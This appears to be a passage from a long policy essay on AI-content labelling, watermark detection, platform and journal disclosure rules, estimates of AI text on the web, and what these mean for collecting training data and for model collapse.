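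The measures also let a user ask an AI service for content without the visible label if she accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months, but this is a limited form of disclosure because outsiders can't consult it. The measures are especially weak for text, because a paragraph pasted into a web form loses the metadata stored in its file. They encourage watermarks, which would remain in the copied text, but don't require them.

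China's labelling rules set no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other laws. How well services comply is hard to judge from abroad. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent audit of platform labels, covers Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, none of which serves mainland China.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users the option of a visible one and supply a free detection tool. The legislature moved the starting date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In January 2027 the law is due to extend to large platforms, which will have to show users any provenance data they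 find and must not knowingly remove it.

This law may help people who collect photographs, but it won't help those who collect essays. The law and Article 50 are both too new for anyone to tell from their enforcement how seriously companies need to take the fines.

### Will the marks keep training data clean?

Labels can keep AI content out of training data only if AI services mark their output, the marks survive editing and copying, platforms keep them, and the people gathering the data read them and discard the marked material. If each of these four steps worked for 80% of AI content, independently of the others, together they would catch only 41% of it. In a pool where 40% of articles contain AI material, discarding the ones caught would reduce that share to 28%.

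The evidence is strongest for the claim that AI services mark their output. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them, more than two months before the deadline for older systems. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that watermark their text, including several released well before August, though six of the older ones may not do so reliably under unusual settings. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. A European law has thus changed text that Americans write and collect. Anthropic also marks translations, which the EU exempts, so its practice may help someone collecting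 Danish prose more than the law does.

Downloadable models are harder to cover. These watermarks depend on how the model picks each word, so a person running one on her own computer can switch them off, regardless of the provider's legal duty.

Anthropic expects a text watermark to withstand light editing but not a complete rewrite. The freelancer replaced the opening and corrected some facts, so much of the watermark would probably remain in the other paragraphs. If she had asked a different system, one that doesn't watermark its output, to rephrase the whole draft, the watermark would probably have disappeared.

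Watermark detectors miss a lot of marked text even when nobody has edited it. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the Google method on which Anthropic based its own. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, the detector recognised 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56–59% of those twice as long. It did barely better than chance on computer code.

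These results come from two fairly small open models and a simple detector, so the companies' own systems may do better, and longer articles give a detector more text to analyse. But at a detection rate of 57%, a collector who scanned 1,000 short articles, 400 of them AI-written, marked and unedited, would discard 228 of the AI articles and, by mistake, six human ones. About 22% of the articles she kept would be AI-written.

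Platforms are a serious obstacle to labelling pictures and video, but they matter less for text, because the watermark is in the words and stays there when someone copies them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their test files in 59 posts, the platforms labelled 36 (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X only seven. TikTok and YouTube labelled nothing made with OpenAI's tools, although those files carried several signals. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read.

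The researchers also searched for ordinary topics such as war, floods and Trump. They judged 43 of the 400 posts they examined to be deepfakes, and only 14 of those carried a platform's AI label. Labels were much more common on posts found through words such as "madewithai", whose creators had already mentioned AI. Platform labels may therefore help least where people are hiding AI use. The sample is small, and the audit doesn't establish that any platform broke the law. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but doesn't strictly require them.

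Data collectors can at least read the labels that exist. Rijsbosch and colleagues extracted them from the platforms' web pages and metadata, and a crawler could do the same.

Reading text watermarks is much harder, because a detector needs the secret key. Anthropic currently offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers, educators and some others, and to selected businesses checking their own Claude output. Rival AI developers gathering training data aren't on that list. Anthropic can look for Claude's text and Google can look for Gemini's, which should help each company avoid training on its own model's writing, but neither can use its key to find the other model's text. Nemecek and colleagues found no detection interface that providers share.

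This arrangement looks narrower than the Commission's guidelines, under which anyone who might encounter the content should have a way to detect it. Anthropic describes its access policy as consistent with the code of practice and plans to widen access. The February 2027 deadline could matter more if it leads to a detector that works across companies and that anyone can run, although Article 50 would not require data collectors to use it.

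The freelancer's editor may get access sooner, since media organisations are already eligible, and that would change the freelancer's incentives. The editor would have a 56% chance of detecting an AI draft. With $3,000 in future commissions at stake, hiding one would cost the freelancer $1,680 on average, far more than the $400 she loses by disclosing it. A 1% rate of false alarms would cost an innocent writer only $30 on average, too little to make her declare AI use falsely. These figures assume that the editor checks every submission and that the freelancer used Claude and kept most of its wording. If she told her editor, the magazine could review the article, accept responsibility for it and lawfully publish it without a label.

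## Disclosure rules of platforms, publishers and journals

EU law lets the freelancer's magazine print her article without a label once an editor has reviewed it, but the magazine can still require one under its own rules. Private rules affect far more people than copyright registration or court orders do, since anyone who uploads a book, a song or a research paper has to accept the terms of a platform, publisher or journal. Honesty depends most on how the platform responds when a person admits to using AI. It may reject the work, record the answer privately, label the work publicly, or label it and also pay less for it or promote it less.

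Suppose the freelancer has a chatbot draft a short book. It would earn $2,000 on a platform if readers thought she wrote it herself, and her older titles there will earn another $2,000. If the platform discovers the hidden AI use, it removes all her books, so s is $4,000. As before, hiding AI use pays when q × s is less than d. The table is based on the assumptions that a public label reduces the book's sales by a tenth and that a label combined with less promotion reduces them by half.

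| What the platform does with an admission | Cost of disclosing (d) | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the book | $2,000 | 50% | Nothing, because the book never appears |
| Records it privately | $0 | Hiding never pays | Nothing |
| Shows a label | $200 | 5% | The label |
| Shows a label and promotes the book less | $1,000 | 25% | The label |

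A ban might persuade her to write the book herself, as intended. But once she has an AI draft, a ban gives her more reason to hide it than any of the other rules does.

Private disclosure costs nothing for either the freelancer or an author who used no AI. If that author faces a 2% chance of a false accusation that sticks, leaving the box empty costs him $80 on average, so he is better off ticking it. A label that costs him $200 is enough to stop him. If the platform also catches one hidden AI book in ten, hiding costs the freelancer $400 on average, so she discloses. At those odds, only the plain public label leads both to answer truthfully.

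### What the platforms require

Amazon KDP requires authors to declare AI-generated content but keeps their declarations private. The requirement also applies to cover art and to older books that authors edit and republish. Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026* reports that buyers don't see the declaration on the book's page and that disclosing doesn't measurably hurt sales. This vendor's blog is not a strong source, but if buyers don't see the declaration, it would follow that disclosing doesn't hurt sales.

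YouTube uses public labels. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare realistic AI footage and any AI music that is a video's main focus. They needn't declare cartoons, cosmetic edits or AI-written scripts. A presenter can therefore read an AI-written script aloud without a label, and a developer who trains on the transcript gets AI-generated text that looks like human speech.

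YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes two changes from May 2026. The label for realistic AI content moved to a prominent place just below the video, or onto the picture itself for short clips. YouTube also began adding labels when its systems detect substantial photorealistic AI that the creator has not disclosed. Creators can remove most automatic labels they think are wrong, but not if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or carries metadata identifying it as AI-made.

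YouTube promises that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk losing the video or their place in its revenue-sharing programme. These rules combine a small d with a larger s, as the inequality implies they should, although YouTube can't stop viewers from skipping a labelled video.

Steam, the PC game store run by Valve, has required developers to disclose AI use since January 2024 and shows much of each developer's answer on the game's page. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule to AI content that players encounter, such as art, sound, story and translation, and said that coding assistants were not its focus. According to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026), Valve said on 3 November that its reviewers check before release whether developers have disclosed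 AI use properly. Valve's *Content Survey* explains that reviewers compare the answers with the game itself. This could reveal obvious errors, such as a character with six fingers, but probably not AI-written dialogue that has been edited well.

The music service Deezer uses its own detector to identify AI-generated music instead of relying on musicians to disclose it. It tags fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer (2026) describes withholding royalties from streams it detects as fraudulent, typically bots playing a track to collect money. An AI track with real listeners can still earn royalties, contrary to the impression news reports sometimes give, though fewer people will come across it.

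Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned AI music in January 2026. The rule, quoted in Rolling Stone UK's *Bandcamp bans any music made with AI*, covers anything "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI". Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious tracks and, Blunt Magazine reports, reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated". But in a study cited by the law firm CMS, 97% of participants couldn't tell whether tracks were wholly AI-generated. Bandcamp may therefore miss most hidden AI use and still remove albums by musicians who followed the rule.

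Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, because they were often wrong, looked convincing and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. The company later restricted moderators' power to remove answers and suspend users over suspected AI use, because it thought they were punishing innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June 2023, partly over this restriction, which they thought was letting AI answers through.

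### Bans and tags in open-source software

Open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept improvements from outsiders, have tried both bans and labels. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a ban in 2025 because its maintainers doubted that contributors could certify, as the project requires, that they have the right to submit AI-generated code under its licence.

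The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system, accepts AI-assisted code but asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. A person must still sign the contribution and take responsibility for it. The tag does contributors little harm if maintainers judge the code on its merits, but contributors who expect maintainers to review tagged code last have a reason to omit it.

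A lower acceptance rate for tagged code wouldn't settle which of these happens, because the AI-assisted code might be worse. Reviewers would have to judge the same work with different statements attached. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined this question for research papers, with AI systems as the reviewers, and found no evidence of a penalty for disclosing AI assistance. Some reviewers penalised papers disclosing that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalised papers disclosing that AI had done all the work. Human maintainers may behave differently, but if they don't, contributors have little to fear from tagging code they directed and checked themselves.

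### How many researchers disclose

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran an AI-text detector on papers submitted to ten of its journals to compare AI use with disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector flagged AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, 10% of the methods sections and 4.8% of the peer reviews. The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, but fewer than a quarter did, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

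The gap was about as wide in the first half of 2025, when the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts but only 9% of submissions included a disclosure of AI use. Even if all the disclosures came from flagged papers, a data collector who discarded those papers would still have a set in which about 30% of the abstracts were flagged.

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched a broader range of scientific papers for disclosures of AI writing assistance. They found disclosures in 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, or about 0.1%. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that AI use exceeded disclosure by about 40 to 1 in that quarter, which they interpret as one disclosing paper for every 40 that show signs of AI use.

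That interpretation is too strong. The figure of 40 is the estimated share of *text* that AI wrote, which must have been about 17%, divided by the share of *papers* with a disclosure. If AI wrote a third of the text in each affected paper, about half of all papers would be affected and the ratio would be nearer 120 to 1. But He and Bu may have missed some disclosures, which would lower the ratio. They searched only the methods and acknowledgements, while many journals ask for a statement just before the references. Authors plainly underreported AI use, but it is uncertain by how much.

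Other researchers have counted what authors declare without running a detector.

| Where | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 13 JAMA Network medical journals, submissions | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group medical journals, submissions | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| EMNLP, a conference on language technology, accepted papers | 2025 | 40% |
| ICLR, a machine learning conference, submissions | 2026 | 64% |

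The JAMA figures come from Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, who found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. The BMJ figure comes from AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, who contrast it in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI. Those surveys covered any use in research, though, some of which wouldn't need declaring. NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It reports that a detector classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers analysed.

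The JAMA and BMJ journals ask every author, so asking directly isn't enough to produce the disclosure rates seen at the two computer science conferences. The conference papers are somewhat newer, and computer scientists are more comfortable with using AI and admitting it. Doctors may be more worried about the consequences. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals rarely explain how they treat a disclosure, so an author may fear that a well-written manuscript will score lower if it includes one. Many journals also require authors to disclose AI "editing" but not grammar checks, and an author may struggle to tell which she did.

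The conference disclosures are also less informative than one might expect from their number. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* analysed 13,867 of them and found that authors most often mentioned using AI to polish text and edit code. In the accompanying survey, 109 researchers thought disclosure was much more necessary when AI proposed hypotheses or developed the theory. None of the four big computing societies specifies which details a disclosure statement must contain. Authors may therefore be disclosing the uses that are easiest to admit.

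### Newspapers, and what detectors get wrong

The largest study of journalism found even less disclosure. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers, all from the summer of 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use.

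If those seven are typical, a collector who filters out every local news article with a disclosure would reduce the share of AI-flagged articles only from 9.1% to 8.8%.

Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed AI and two banned it, so most of these writers probably broke no published rule. Heavier penalties for breaking AI rules would have no effect at a newspaper that has no such rules.

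Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which has an interest in the detector looking reliable. But when they tested it on opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot, it wrongly flagged five of 5,029, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. Even if the false alarm rate were ten times higher, about 11% of the flagged articles would be human-written, and the disclosure rate among the rest would rise only from 3.5% to about 3.9%. The AACR's check on older abstracts found a similarly low false alarm rate of 0.22%.

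False alarms therefore can't explain the gap between use and disclosure, and any AI text the detector missed would widen it. When Russell and colleagues ran a second detector on 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, it agreed on only 78%. They attribute the disagreement mostly to articles that mix human and AI text, which are hard to classify. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a published article that Pangram rated 93% human even though the article openly credited many passages to ChatGPT. That is a single document, but the freelancer's half-rewritten draft is the same sort of mixture.

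A more serious problem is that a detector can't establish how a person used AI. Evanko and Di Natale couldn't distinguish an abstract that AI wrote from one that it translated or edited. Some flagged authors may have written their own abstract, asked a chatbot to fix the English and believed that they had nothing to declare. The AACR's detector flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as others, which fits this explanation. The gap between detected and disclosed use therefore overstates how many people broke a rule. The distinction matters less to someone collecting human writing, because the wording is partly a machine's either way.

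### Do labels cost sales or ratings?

Steam is the best place to look for an effect outside the laboratory, because it has public labels, millions of customers and open reviews. Critics of the labels are sure they do harm. Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* that Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, calls the label a "Scarlet Letter" that makes success "much, much, much harder". Epic owns a rival store, which showed no comparable label in late 2025.

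The review data are much less clear. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words associated with complaints about AI. The rate was 22.3% for games with an AI label and 17.2% for games without one. The comparison covered only 70 labelled and 19 unlabelled games, so the difference could be anything from −3 to +13 percentage points and isn't statistically significant. The search terms included "lazy" and "soulless", which players also use about bad games made without AI. Reviews of labelled games were more negative in tone overall, but the researchers didn't control for game quality.

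*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found a larger gap: the share of positive reviews was 11.9 percentage points lower for labelled games. However, it rejects this gap as evidence that labelled games are reviewed unusually badly, because almost any ordinary set of games would look bad beside its comparison group. Every game in that group had at least 80% positive reviews, and half had about 98% or more.

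Neither study separates the effect of the label from the effect of the game itself. To do that, researchers would need the same game sold with and without a label, or a sudden rule change that forced some developers to add one. The January 2026 rewrite of the rule might allow the reverse test, since games that used AI only for coding could drop their labels.

CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that, in a community count of 63,600 games, the share disclosing AI content rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. Much of the rise must reflect growing AI use, and nobody knows how many developers still hide it. But half of all new releases would hardly carry the label if it ruined a game's chances. As labels become more common, each one probably does less harm, because customers can't avoid labelled games as easily and a developer who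 discloses no longer stands out.

Partial disclosure seems to earn little goodwill. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), players give no credit to developers who admit to AI sound but not to visibly AI-made artwork. In the inequality, such a developer incurs d and is still exposed to s.

### Do strict rules reduce AI use?

He and Bu found that AI text grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. They studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers, and got the same result with several methods of estimating AI text. Nearly all the policies required disclosure and only 27 journals banned AI, so the result is weak evidence about bans. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to have an effect.

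The policies may not have increased disclosure much either. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of the journals had one. The comparison is rough because journals differ in size and 76 papers is a small number.

In late 2023 the AACR banned reviewers, but not authors, from using AI. The number of reviews flagged by a detector fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then rose again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but those counts give 26%, and a difference of 12 could easily be chance. By 2024, with the ban in force, the detector was flagging about one review in twenty.

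Reviewers rarely admit to using AI where it is forbidden. The rate of declared use was at most 0.9% at each of JAMA's journals, and Perlis and colleagues suggest that guidance against AI use may be why. Reviewers may have followed that guidance, or they may have used AI without declaring it. The AACR's experience makes it hard to believe that they all complied, and the freelancers surveyed by Hwang and colleagues also volunteered less about their AI use where it was banned.

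Bans may work better where someone supervises the work. The AI detector Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, against 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that big newspapers have stricter editorial controls. Big newspapers also have more reporters and less need for AI, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged opinion pieces about six times as often as other articles. Many of those pieces came from politicians, executives and scientists outside the newsroom.

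### Why platforms penalise AI anyway

Platforms have reasons besides honesty for bans and penalties, including the volume of submissions. Venable (2026), a law firm, cites a streaming service that was receiving nearly 75,000 AI tracks a day in April 2026, about 44% of its uploads. Another service removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. Even if every track were labeled perfectly, the company would still have to store them, and human musicians would still compete with them for attention. Volunteers who review code have the same problem on a smaller scale, because an AI system can take a minute to write a contribution that takes an hour to check.

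Fraud is another argument for penalising AI music. Deezer classified up to 85% of streams of AI tracks as fraudulent, whereas TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud* puts the figure for its whole catalogue at about 8%. Venable describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times, collecting more than $8 million in royalties. This is a strong argument for penalising fake listening, but a weaker one for penalising everyone who discloses AI use, because a person running thousands of bots won't fill in the disclosure form truthfully.

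Bandcamp's reason is that it wants fans to be confident that people made the music they buy. An AI label wouldn't satisfy a customer who wants a shop without AI music. Defenders of Steam's disclosure rule make a milder version of this argument. The developer Mike Bithell calls the case for keeping customers less informed "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index.

Critics reply that penalties encourage people to hide their AI use. The inequality supports this argument where detection is poor. A musician who admits to using AI on Bandcamp is certain to lose the sale, but would probably keep it by saying nothing, because listeners can't tell. The argument is much weaker at Deezer. If Deezer's detector catches, say, nine in ten fully AI-generated tracks, a musician gains little by hiding one, and Deezer can limit promotion without relying on musicians to disclose. The penalty would still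 encourage musicians to mix in enough human material to avoid the tag.

Sweeney's other objection is that AI will soon be part of nearly every game, so the label won't help distinguish between them. The Steam count suggests he may be right about a simple yes-or-no label. A description of which parts AI made would still be informative, even if every game included one.

### Who can read the record

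Rules that make it easy to be honest don't always leave a record that outsiders can read. Declarations to Amazon, for example, are private. Many journals print the authors' statement on AI use in the paper, where a crawler collects it along with the text. But He and Bu found that a few ask for it only in the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see.

Steam's AI disclosures are easy to use. Outsiders have counted them in bulk, and *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* uses data from an interface that lets software read them. The descriptions can distinguish AI artwork from AI dialogue, which helps someone who wants only human writing. Since January 2026, a missing label has no longer implied that people wrote the code.

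The accuracy of Deezer's tags depends on its detector. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Billboard uses the tags to identify AI music in its charts and that Deezer has begun licensing the detector to other companies.

The tags in open-source projects come closest to what a data collector needs. Each tag is attached to a specific change, names the AI tool and stays in the project's public history, so a collector could remove the tagged changes and keep the rest. The record is incomplete only where contributors leave out the tag. A project that bans AI assistance has no such record, so anyone collecting its code has to trust that contributors obeyed the ban.

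Bandcamp's ban on AI music raises the same question of trust, but AI developers aren't supposed to benefit from the ban because the site also forbids anyone to train machine learning models on its content, according to Hypebot's *Bandcamp bans AI music*.

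## AI text in the data that models are first trained on

An "Assisted-by" tag lets data collectors leave out AI-assisted code, but very few webpages have a similar label. Researchers therefore use detectors to estimate how much of the web is AI text. Their estimates range from a tenth to a half, partly because they count different things.

### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, analyses 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pre-training. It estimates that about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026. The share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with fewer than five a year in the two years before.

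The team corrected for the detector's mistakes. On pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, the free detector Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. On texts known to be AI-written, it caught about 73% in English but only 36% in other languages. The final error range, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow given how inaccurate the detector is. More than half of the non-English pages are in languages on which nobody had tested the detector. A second detector, meant as an independent check on English pages, did about as well as chance on real webpages. However, Visokay and colleagues point to several biases that would make their figure too low.

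In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same free detector on 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 crawl and flagged 10%, far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages from a month later. Correcting the 10% for false alarms and missed AI text would raise it only to about 13%. The rest of the gap may come from how the teams prepared the pages and where they set the detector's threshold. Pew also ran a commercial detector on 62,370 pages and got similar totals, so the free detector alone can't explain the gap. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the AI share of English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

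Among newer pages, the share is higher. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found 35%, for sites newly published by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new English articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, with no further rise. Graphite is a marketing firm, but it tested three detectors on older articles and found false alarm rates below 2%. Its plateau is compatible with the growth found elsewhere, because even if the AI share of new articles stays at half, the share of all articles keeps rising towards half as new ones are added.

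*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified 20.9% of the sites it sampled from January to July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The paper calls this a lower bound because its detector misses text from the newest models.

Much of the disagreement concerns texts like the freelancer's, which are partly human and carry no label.

| Study | AI share | Of what | When does a mixed text count as AI? |
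|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% | Webpages in any language, August 2026 | When AI generated or edited it |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% | English webpages, July 2026 | When it scores at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% | New English sites, mid-2025 | When the detector classes its longest paragraph as AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| Graphite | 50% | New English articles, early 2026 | When most of it is AI text, or when one of the detectors calls it mixed |
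| He and Govindan | 20.9% | Sites with at least 15 pages of English prose, 2026 | Only when most of the site appears machine-written |

The choice of detector matters as much as the definition. Visokay and colleagues tested their two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with AI, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts, and the second detector flagged 34%. Graphite never tested its detectors on AI drafts that people had edited, like the freelancer's.

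### How a model forgets red hats

The best-known worry about AI text in training data is model collapse, which Burden and colleagues illustrate with an example about hats. Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue, and a model learns about hats from 20 random examples. There is an 82% chance that all 20 are blue, in which case the model writes only about blue hats. If its output makes up half of the text available to the next developer, red hats fall to 0.5% of the examples, and the chance that the next 20 include no red hats rises to 90%.

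Sometimes the sample does include a red hat, and the model then writes about red hats too often. But a model trained on a sample with no red hats can't bring them back, so over many rounds the rare case tends to disappear. Real models train on far more than 20 examples, but their data also includes things far rarer than red hats, some of which appear only a few times in the whole collection.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, tuned the next model on the replacement, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

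That exception became the main reply. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers don't throw away the old web when new pages appear. They compared replacing the data with adding to it, in a simple statistical model where they could calculate the error exactly. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If the output joins a growing pile, the newest batch is an ever smaller part of the whole, and the error is at most

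1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's. After ten generations, that is a factor of ten against a factor of about 1.5. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same contrast.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes another theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a model's error can stay bounded without shrinking as the developer adds data. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse across the field, some of which conflict. They concluded that the most catastrophic versions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data, and are easy to avoid.

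The milder concern that AI text dilutes rare human material is harder to dismiss. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 human references to hats, ten of them to red hats, and AI systems add 9,000 references to blue hats. The ten red references remain, but their share of the collection falls from 1% to 0.1%. *Position* (2026) warns that such losses may fall hardest on dialects, minority viewpoints and languages with little text online, which are already rare in the data.

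The web shows some narrowing of content. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another in meaning 33% more than human-written sites did, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety of style as AI text became more common, but their test compared only 33 monthly samples, so it could have missed a small loss.

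### AI text that developers choose

Developers also train on AI text deliberately, often with good results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased webpages and two-thirds web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Textbook-style text written by a model gave worse results than web text when it made up all or two-thirds of the data, but improved results at one-third once there was enough data. The study covered single rounds of training on fairly small models, so it can't show what happens over many generations of models trained on earlier models'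 output.

*It's All Training* (2026) trains models entirely on synthetic text, which other models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One of these models scored 16–17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same design, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents, even after those two had received extra training in answering questions. It scored lower than a similar-sized commercial model on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of sources. The method still relies on human text, because volunteers wrote and checked the source articles.

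A developer who makes synthetic data this way knows which model wrote each passage, from what source and with what instructions, and can discard the failures. She knows none of this about the freelancer's article when she collects it. The success of synthetic data therefore doesn't show that undisclosed AI text is harmless, nor does the jackrabbit example show that all AI text is harmful.

Some harms would remain even if every writer disclosed their use of AI. Repetitive spam is poor training material whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a developer can filter for quality without knowing which. If people stop writing about red hats, labelling AI text won't replace what they would have written. Disclosure in 2026 also can't recover a 2021 web crawl that a developer has deleted.

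Other harms arise because the developer doesn't know which of her data is AI-written. Suppose she mixes one-third synthetic text with two-thirds web text, as Kang and colleagues did. If 24% of that web text is already AI-written, her real mixture is 49% AI. The higher share may matter little if her synthetic text is rephrased web pages, for which the exact proportion made little difference, but it could matter a lot if it is textbook-style text. She also can't tell which model the hidden text came from, so she can't avoid picking up a rival system's habits. Anyone who uses the collection to study how people write will mistake chatbot phrasing for human usage. Disclosure would prevent these harms, but it would only make collapse in the strict sense easier to avoid.

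### Free machine text and expensive human text

Copyright can make human text more expensive to train on than AI text. In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in text that an AI system wrote, so a developer needs no copyright licence to copy it, though a chatbot's terms of use may forbid customers to train rival systems on its output. Human text may need a licence. American developers argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows certain kinds of copying, and courts are still deciding how far the exception extends. EU law allows text mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that it remains uncertain whether this permission covers AI training.

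A developer on a tight budget therefore has a legal reason to prefer machine text, while a seller has a reason to pass it off as human. Suppose a publisher offers an archive of 10,000 articles at $10 each, and AI wrote 2,400 of them. If the publisher discloses this, the buyer can refuse to pay for those articles, which would cost the publisher $24,000 in revenue. If it doesn't, the buyer pays that amount for text that anyone may copy.

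The sums in real deals are far larger. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's agreement with Google about $60 million a year. HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence. Public accounts of these deals cover price, duration and access, but don't appear to mention any guarantee that people wrote the text. A book publisher could pass on to AI companies the promises about AI that some authors now make to it. Reddit would find this harder because its users write under pseudonyms and don't sign contracts about how they write their posts.

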